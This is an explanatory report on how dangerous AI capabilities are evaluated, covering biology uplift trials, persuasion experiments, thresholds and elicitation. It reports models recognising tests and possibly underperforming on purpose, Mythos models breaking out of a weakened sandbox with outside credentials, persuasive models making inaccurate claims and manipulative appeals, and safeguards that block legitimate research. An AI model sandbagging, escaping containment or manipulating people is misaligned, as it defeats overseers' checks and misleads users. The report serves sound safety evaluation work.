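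In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. Only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the physical work. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that many had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the physical stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

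If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, the models' mistakes plausibly explain part of the null result. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. That is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but it does not show how large the increase would be.

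### Trials with newer models

Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, scheduled a follow-up for later in 2026. As of November, no laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models seems to have published results. The first trial took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four new leading models while it was running. METR's article proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster written tests. According to the article, the first trial cost $1.9 million, compared with estimates of $2.9 million for building LAB-Bench and $0.4 million for VCT.

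Repeating the trial with the same number of people may not show whether AI models help, unless the effect is large. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 7% of people with AI models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. A trial with about 76 people in each group could not reliably distinguish either figure from 6.6%, but it would detect a rise from 5% to 25% more than 90% of the time. The forecasters said that such a result would raise their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, including an accidental one, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

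### Whether passing these tests means real danger

Critics of the tests argue that written instructions leave out most of what a biologist knows. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares laboratory work to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching others and failing repeatedly under supervision. A University of Cambridge article on AI-enabled biological threats calls the move from design to physical work "a significant pinch point". Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found even professional researchers get less help from AI in the laboratory than elsewhere.

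The trial gives this argument mixed support. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which fits the idea that people learn physical skills by watching. Growing cells was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the people without AI models managed it with no teacher, and five of them completed the whole core sequence. Tacit knowledge may be a weaker barrier than many experts assume, at least for some tasks.

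Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed people from Cold War weapons programmes, makes a different objection, that a person who needs a model's help can't tell when its advice is wrong. This is a serious problem for novices, and the wrong materials in the DNA task are an example. It matters less as models make fewer mistakes, and less for trained biologists, who can spot some of them.

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, argue that AI is increasing the number of people who can obtain rare expertise. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Richard Moulange points to AI-designed viruses that infect only bacteria and that worked better than the best natural ones. That is strong evidence that AI can help with design, but it doesn't show that a novice could do the laboratory work.

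An attack also requires materials and a motive. Very few people want to cause mass death, but spreading expertise could still increase the number of attackers. Suppose one person in a million would attempt an attack if able to. The expected number of attackers would be 0.1 if 100,000 people had the ability, and ten if AI raised the number of capable people to ten million. Whether AI could have anything like that effect depends on the other barriers. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, so their trial did not measure how many people would fail to get them.

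The dispute is hardest to settle for people who already have some training. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-term Resilience, a British think tank, suggests that people with advanced biology degrees may gain more from AI than novices do. A laboratory trial could test this, but experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when the work is new. Until someone runs such a trial, the null result for novices is poor evidence that AI gives experts no dangerous help.

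### What secrecy costs outside reviewers

Most leading AI companies keep their biosecurity tests private, according to *BioTIER* (2026). They have good reason to, since a detailed question could teach an attacker something and published questions can leak into training data. A few participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found questions from LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam online.

However, as with FrontierMath, outsiders can't check a private answer key, and they can't judge how well the test matches its threat model. Errors in a biology test could make a dangerous model look safe. Li and colleagues add that private tests slow research on reducing the risk, because outside researchers can't use them to check whether a safeguard works.

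Hindustan Times says that VCT has 322 questions, while *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says it has 279, of which 172 require images. The two figures may describe different versions of the test, but readers can't tell whether scores from different reports cover the same questions. The Beam report also uses the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Experts answered only the questions selected for them, so their score can't be compared directly with a model's score on the whole test.

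Developers could reduce these problems without publishing the questions by letting independent experts inspect the tests under a confidentiality agreement. They could also publish the version of each test, the conditions for its human baseline, and each model's result on every question, with the questions identified only by number. Reviewers could then compare models question by question and look for suspicious patterns in the answer key without learning anything dangerous.

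## Testing persuasion

Persuasion can't be graded with an answer key, because the same message may convince one person and annoy another. Testers must measure whether a message changes what people think or do, either by running an experiment on people, as in the randomised trials of help with biology, or by simulating one. Experiments are slow and expensive. Simulations cost less, but researchers have rarely tested whether they predict real changes of mind.

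### How an experiment works

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. Participants first rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100. They were then randomly assigned either to talk with a model instructed to persuade them or to join a control group. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and afterwards both groups rated the position again. Other studies add a group that talks with a human persuader, and many have the control group chat about a neutral topic.

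The effect is the difference between the groups' average ratings afterwards, usually adjusted for the first ratings. Suppose 1,000 people talk with a model, another 1,000 form the control group, and both groups start at an average of 50. If the averages afterwards are 60 and 52, the effect is eight points. The other two points are excluded because the control group rose by that much without the model. If people's adjusted ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.2 to 9.8. An average effect of eight points could mean that everyone moved a little or that one person in ten moved by 80 points.

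### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to offer facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, while simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible had an effect of 8.3. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Using ten times as much computation in training added about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

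Later training can also make a small model persuasive. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about six points to nine, about the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

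The gains came with lower accuracy. Across all conversations, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% with the factual strategy and 78% with the others. The factual strategy also raised the number of claims per conversation from under 10 to more than 25, so each conversation contained roughly twice as many accurate claims and more than four times as many inaccurate ones.

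The false claims don't seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than before. But this was a weak test, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models with five groups of human persuaders. The table shows effects on attitudes, in points relative to a neutral chat.

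| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw how far each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person. Their improvement of about one point was not statistically significant.

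The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. This is good evidence that the advantage comes from how much the AI can write, although the experiment limited length and speed together and can't separate their effects.

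The software also stopped people from pasting text or typing while they waited for a reply. Those rules kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but a real campaigner could paste a prepared paragraph, which might narrow the gap. The result applies to typed conversations between strangers. Debaters and canvassers might do better in person.

In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3p, and 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by 6.6p. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. If it were 11.6p, the AI would be less than twice as effective. The 14.7p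 difference between the two effects is estimated more precisely, with an interval from 11.3p to 18.1p.

### Cheaper substitutes

The simplest substitute is to ask people how persuasive a text seems. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings when it classed its model o1 as a medium persuasion risk. They cite earlier research in which ratings rarely correlated with measured effects. Raters also disagree with each other. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), 25 AI researchers favoured texts written as natural narratives, while AI judges leaned towards a more formal structure, and neither preference shows which texts would have changed more minds.

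AI judges can also count the tactics a model uses. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In conversations about public policy, an AI judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the model's replies when the model had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when the model had only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions often had similar effects on what people believed and did. People changed their minds less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, though it may have used these appeals mostly on people who were already resisting. Counting tactics is therefore a reasonable way to measure how a model behaves, but it predicts poorly whether the model will persuade people.

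Other tests replace the person with a model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini as a voter and found that nearly all the models tested could persuade o4-mini more than half the time. That result depends on how easily o4-mini is persuaded, which may be quite different from how easily people are.

*Ψ-Bench* (2026) tried to make simulated people more realistic by giving them the profiles of real participants. An AI judge gave similar scores to conversations with the simulated and real people. This suggests that the conversations look alike, but it doesn't show that both groups changed their minds equally. Akbulut and colleagues found that the model used manipulative tactics more often in their simulations than with real people. A better check would compare changes in stated belief. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief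 Tracing* (2026) collected repeated belief reports from people and also ran three simulated targets, the sort of data this check needs.

The most promising substitute is probably Hackenburg and colleagues' model for predicting changes of mind, because they trained it on real ones. Using it to choose replies raised the persuasive effect of open-weight models by 2.3 points, but raised the effect of developers' own finished models by only about 0.6. Counting checkable claims takes even less work. In the 2026 experiments, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of conversations. However, a developer could easily manipulate that count, and it predicts only attitudes.

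### Attitudes and actions

A change of attitude may not lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting signatures. It raised the share who signed by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others.

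The researchers tried 15 versions of the conversation in the first study and eight in the second. Across these versions, the effects on attitudes and on signing had a correlation of 0.05 in the first study and 0.18 in the second. With so few versions, the true correlation could be around 0.5 or higher, so these figures are weak evidence that the two effects have different causes. The poor result for the factual strategy is better evidence of this.

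Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A test that measures only attitudes can therefore miss a model's ability to get supporters to act, which may matter more in an election than converting opponents.

### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. For the comparison with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the original request.

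Some of the effect seems to last, because if it had kept shrinking to 40% of its size every month, nothing measurable would have remained after ten months. But the immediate effect was nearly seven times as large as the lasting one, so tests that stop when the conversation ends overstate a model's influence.

### Reach and persuasiveness

Participants in these experiments are paid for their attention. Researchers may also exclude people who make little effort. For example, *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* excluded participants whose messages averaged fewer than ten characters. This makes sense when measuring how much a conversation can persuade someone, but a campaign's overall effect also depends on how many voters ignore it.

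Chen and colleagues tested how hard it is to get people to start talking with a chatbot. They ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for doing so. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. In the survey experiments, the chatbots had been about as persuasive as campaign videos. Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertising.

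That comparison depends heavily on Chen and colleagues' assumption that videos would be only 1% as effective in the real world as in the survey, while chatbots would be fully as effective. The experts they consulted gave a median estimate of 14% for videos. At that rate, videos would cost about $7 per voter, and even a chatbot twice as persuasive as the ones tested would cost more. The study's cost figures are therefore poor evidence that chatbots are the cheaper way to campaign.

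Reaching people is much less of a problem for a company whose chatbot they already use, because it doesn't have to buy their attention. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week. If one of these chatbots raised support for a policy by one percentage point among 100 million users, a million more people would support it. Fraud is different because a criminal may need only a few victims. A model that persuaded one person in a thousand to hand over their savings would do great harm while barely changing the average effect.

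### What limits a persuasion test

A persuasion experiment doesn't saturate the way a quiz does, because it has no fixed list of questions, and a more persuasive model should have a larger effect on the next group of people. But the attitude scale stops at 100, so someone who starts at 90 can rise by only ten points. This may partly explain why the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started with fairly low agreement and 3.7 among those who started with fairly high agreement. There may also be a limit to how far anyone will move in one conversation. If so, the best models would converge on that limit. Since nobody can calculate it in advance, testers could not easily tell whether models had reached it or had stopped improving for other reasons.

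In practice, lack of precision is likely to limit the test first. With the standard deviation of 20 points used earlier, a tester would need about 6,300 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between two models. If each person took 20 minutes and earned £12 an hour, the comparison would cost about £50,000 in pay alone. Following people for ten months costs more, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

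One experiment also covers only one kind of persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro was most effective on financial decisions and least effective on health. Results from India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Testers would have to repeat the experiment for each subject and country they wanted to cover.

Ethics also limits what researchers can test, because they can't try to ruin someone financially to see whether a model could do it. Akbulut and colleagues used invented investment funds and food supplements, and told participants the truth afterwards. Their results show that a model can influence small decisions, but whether it could talk people into seriously harmful ones is still a matter of judgement.

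### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's original policy on dangerous capabilities tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded each risk from low to critical. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three areas and leaves out persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as arguing that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. OpenAI also pointed to its work on standards and state laws for tracing the origin of AI-generated content.

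The blogger was not convinced by this argument and doubted that the harm would stay ordinary and reversible as models improved. Fortune (2025) reports that other critics also objected to the removal. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told the magazine that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators.

The later experiments partly support OpenAI, since most of the effect of one conversation fades and few people choose to discuss politics with an AI. But these experiments tested single conversations with strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. The need for society-wide solutions is also a weak reason to stop tracking persuasion, because regulators would need to know how persuasive models are. Google DeepMind has kept testing for harmful manipulation and published results with Gemini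 3.

Separately, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the new framework no longer required safety tests of models after *fine-tuning*, or further training for a particular purpose. The persuasion research gives his concern some support. Llama 3.1 8B became about 50% more persuasive with help from a model trained to recognise persuasive replies, and a test of the original Llama alone would not have shown this increase.

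## From test results to a decision about a model

A company assessing a model for a dangerous ability usually begins with a *capability threshold*, a written description of the ability that would call for stronger protection. Nobody can safely test for the ability itself, so the company chooses proxy tests and decides which scores would cause concern. It sets those scores below the level it fears, to leave a margin for error. People at the company then weigh all the results and judge whether the model has reached the threshold.

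Anthropic, for example, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1, for help with making known weapons, and CB-2, for help with making novel ones. A *system card* is a developer's report on the tests it ran before releasing a model. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It came to the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

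Stating a threshold in advance makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away, but companies can change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for AI research and novel weapons. A company should revise a threshold when it learns more about a threat. Outsiders can judge the revision more easily if the company reports how its models would have fared under the old wording.

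### What high and low scores can show

A high score is good evidence of an ability, as long as the model did not cheat or remember the answers. A low score rules out a harmful ability only if the testers got the model's best performance and the test was no harder than the harmful task. A model that can't break into a poorly protected network probably can't break into a well-protected one, but failing against the well-protected network is weak evidence that it would fail against the poorly protected one. Passing a test that is easy enough to rule out a harmful ability therefore usually doesn't prove that the model has that ability.

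Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and gives the model a pass-or-fail proxy test. The table uses invented failure rates to show how the result should change the tester's estimate.

| Proxy test | Dangerous models that fail | Harmless models that fail | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good elicitation | 5% | 80% | 1.5% | 54% |
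| Weak elicitation | 60% | 95% | 14% | 67% |
| Saturated | 1% | 5% | 5% | 21% |

When a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20% to 1.5% if elicitation was good, but only to 14% if it was weak. Nearly every model passes the saturated test, so a pass leaves the tester about as uncertain as before.

The number of attempts matters too. If a model fails *n* independent attempts in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It comes from finding the success rate *p* at which *n* straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

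(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For 30 failed attempts, *p* is 9.5%, or about 10% by the rule. A model with that success rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 attempts, all of them failures. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If one broken tool caused all 30 failures, they provide little more evidence than a single failure.

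### Why a low score may be wrong

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the performance testers get from a model and the best that anyone could get from it. It can be larger than a safety margin that seems reasonable. For example, a developer who planned to act at a CORE-Bench score of 70% might lower the threshold to 50% to allow for better elicitation. That developer would still not have acted on Claude Opus 4.5's score of 42%, although the same model scored 78% in another harness.

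Outside testers may have very little time to close the gap. *Section 2*, a summary of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, reports that METR and Epoch AI tested the model before its release under severe time limits. The model still rediscovered four of the five key insights behind an unpublished machine-learning result, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. That is useful evidence of ability, but a score of two under such limits would have done little to rule that ability out. Mythos Preview's score on AISI's simulated network was still rising when the budget ran out, so it is not an upper limit either.

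The margin must also cover how much models could improve before the next round of tests. If the length of task a company's best model can complete doubles every four months, and the company tests every four months, its warning level should be no more than half the length it considers dangerous.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In one experimental training run at OpenAI, the rate at which the model recognised tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Such figures count only the suspicions a model expresses, so the true rates may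 be higher. A model that recognised a test could also deliberately underperform, in which case its low score would not be reassuring.

A model's ability to recognize tests is an even greater problem when the tests measure how it behaves. Anthropic put its models in an isolated test environment, or sandbox, that it had deliberately weakened, and most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. If suspicion alone explained the drop, and the model always behaved well when suspicious, it would have had to suspect a test in about 85% of scenarios. That seems unlikely, so the improvement is probably at least partly real. Anthropic also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal use and outside testing, which don't all depend on the model mistaking a test for real work.

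### Acting before the evidence is complete

A developer can protect a model without first proving that it is dangerous. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its policy, for cybersecurity. OpenAI based this on the test results and experts' assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI took the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology. OpenAI treated those models as "High", the level below Critical, as a precaution.

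By 1 September, OpenAI had run more evaluations and concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that this means the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This claim is much stronger than August's, which was mainly about the limits of the evidence. AISI later found that Astra could take over AISI's hardest simulated network, which fits the September claim, although nobody was defending that network.

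Restricting a model as a precaution can hinder legitimate work even if the model turns out to be harmless. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may mistakenly block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research, along with high-risk security work, and passes the blocked requests to other Claude models.

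Even so, a small chance of danger can justify such costs. If safeguards cost users $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm from a dangerous model, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. In the table above, the chance was still 1.5% after the model had failed a test with good elicitation. A precautionary designation is therefore often reasonable, but it should not be read as a measurement of ability, since two models with the same designation may differ a great deal.

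### When the proxy tests saturate

Once a model passes all the proxy tests, the developer has to rely on other evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of Anthropic's automated tests for AI research in February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model therefore included a survey of 16 of the company's researchers, who said the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher.

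These researchers had used the model in real work, which no benchmark can match. But 16 is a small sample. If they were a random selection and all of them said no, up to about 17% of the company's researchers could still have disagreed, by the same calculation as for failed attempts. They were also judging their own employer's product. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model but thought that Anthropic's process for ruling out dangers was breaking down. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi, who criticised OpenAI for dropping persuasion.)

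METR found that Anthropic's risk report from the same month did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on evidence that the public could not see, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress and a staff survey. METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. This objection matters because a model that cannot replace any researcher might still make all of them much faster.

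For CB-2, Anthropic relies heavily on experts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November system card on an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours. One scenario involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and another involved rare earths. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 thought they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it often misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered.

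The low feasibility scores reasonably support the decision that the model had not reached CB-2. The time savings are less reliable because they are people's guesses and were not measured against teams that had no model. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have changed it. He is right that this is a serious gap, because if a written threshold has no corresponding score, each new model can do slightly better than the last without anyone having to say that the threshold has been passed.

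### A threshold for faster research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research, described in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), covers the company's pace as well as the abilities of a single model. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects a doubling of its pace, so that one year brings as much progress as two would at the baseline. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

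The choice of baseline can decide the result. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 is close to a doubling. But METR's figures imply that the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one, and the speed-up over that pace is only about 1.6-fold. Anthropic's policy uses two comparisons, one with the pace the company would expect without much help from AI and one with its fastest sustained progress without such help.

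In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Mowshowitz objects to the first finding because METR had published its estimate only days earlier. Zinner points out that both documents can be right, since the card covers one model and the filing covers the direction of the whole company.

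Experts who had seen much of the evidence also disagreed. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from METR's later assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had now crossed it.

Relying on expectations is sensible because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already finished. But it also makes the decision hard to check. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects, or when. The evidence that METR could not publish included forecasts for future models.

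### Whether tests that rule out danger are running out

A test can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails part of it. Models now pass many new tests within months, while harder tests take longer to build and need more expensive human baselines. Suppose a test takes six months to build and should stay useful for another year. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it will grow about 23-fold over those 18 months. If a model can complete tasks that take a person 12 hours when work on the test begins, the builders would need tasks that take a person about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

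This argument is strong for fixed tests with known answers. It doesn't follow that today's models are dangerous, since a model can pass every proxy test and still fail at the real task. But if models become dangerous, no accurate test will rule the danger out. Developers then need to find out whether their tests are too easy or the danger is real.

Harder tests can keep comparisons between models informative, but they help rule out a danger only if causing the harm is as hard as passing the test. A model that fails to prove an open conjecture may still be able to help someone make a known pathogen. Harder tests are more useful for ruling out threats that require months of skilled work, such as automating a whole research programme.

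Trials with people measure uplift more directly. A large trial can show that uplift is below some limit, but only for the models, participants and tasks it covers. The laboratory trial of biology novices tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones had replaced them by the time the results appeared in 2026.

Monitoring can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. It can't establish that a model is safe before anyone uses it, and it misses people who run downloaded models on their own computers. Checking a sample of conversations also gives only weak evidence about rare misuse. If reviewers check 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no misuse, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 cases a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations. Monitoring inside a company can be more thorough. At its research threshold, Anthropic plans to record all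 critical AI development activity and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both staff and AI systems.

Outside evaluators can check whether a company's conclusions follow from its private evidence, but the value of their work depends on their access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much deeper access for its study of Anthropic's pace but could not publish most of its best evidence. An outside review can expose a weak argument, as METR's review of the February risk report did. It can't supply evidence the company never collected, and the public still has to trust the reviewers.

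A company that can't rule out an ability can still treat the model as dangerous, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. The decision then depends on the safeguards, which need tests of their own. Under its policy, Anthropic aims to find more ways around its safeguards through internal testing than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes, who earn rewards for finding them. By the rule of three, if 300 attempts to get past a safeguard all fail, the true success rate could still be 1%, and a determined attacker can try more than 300 times.
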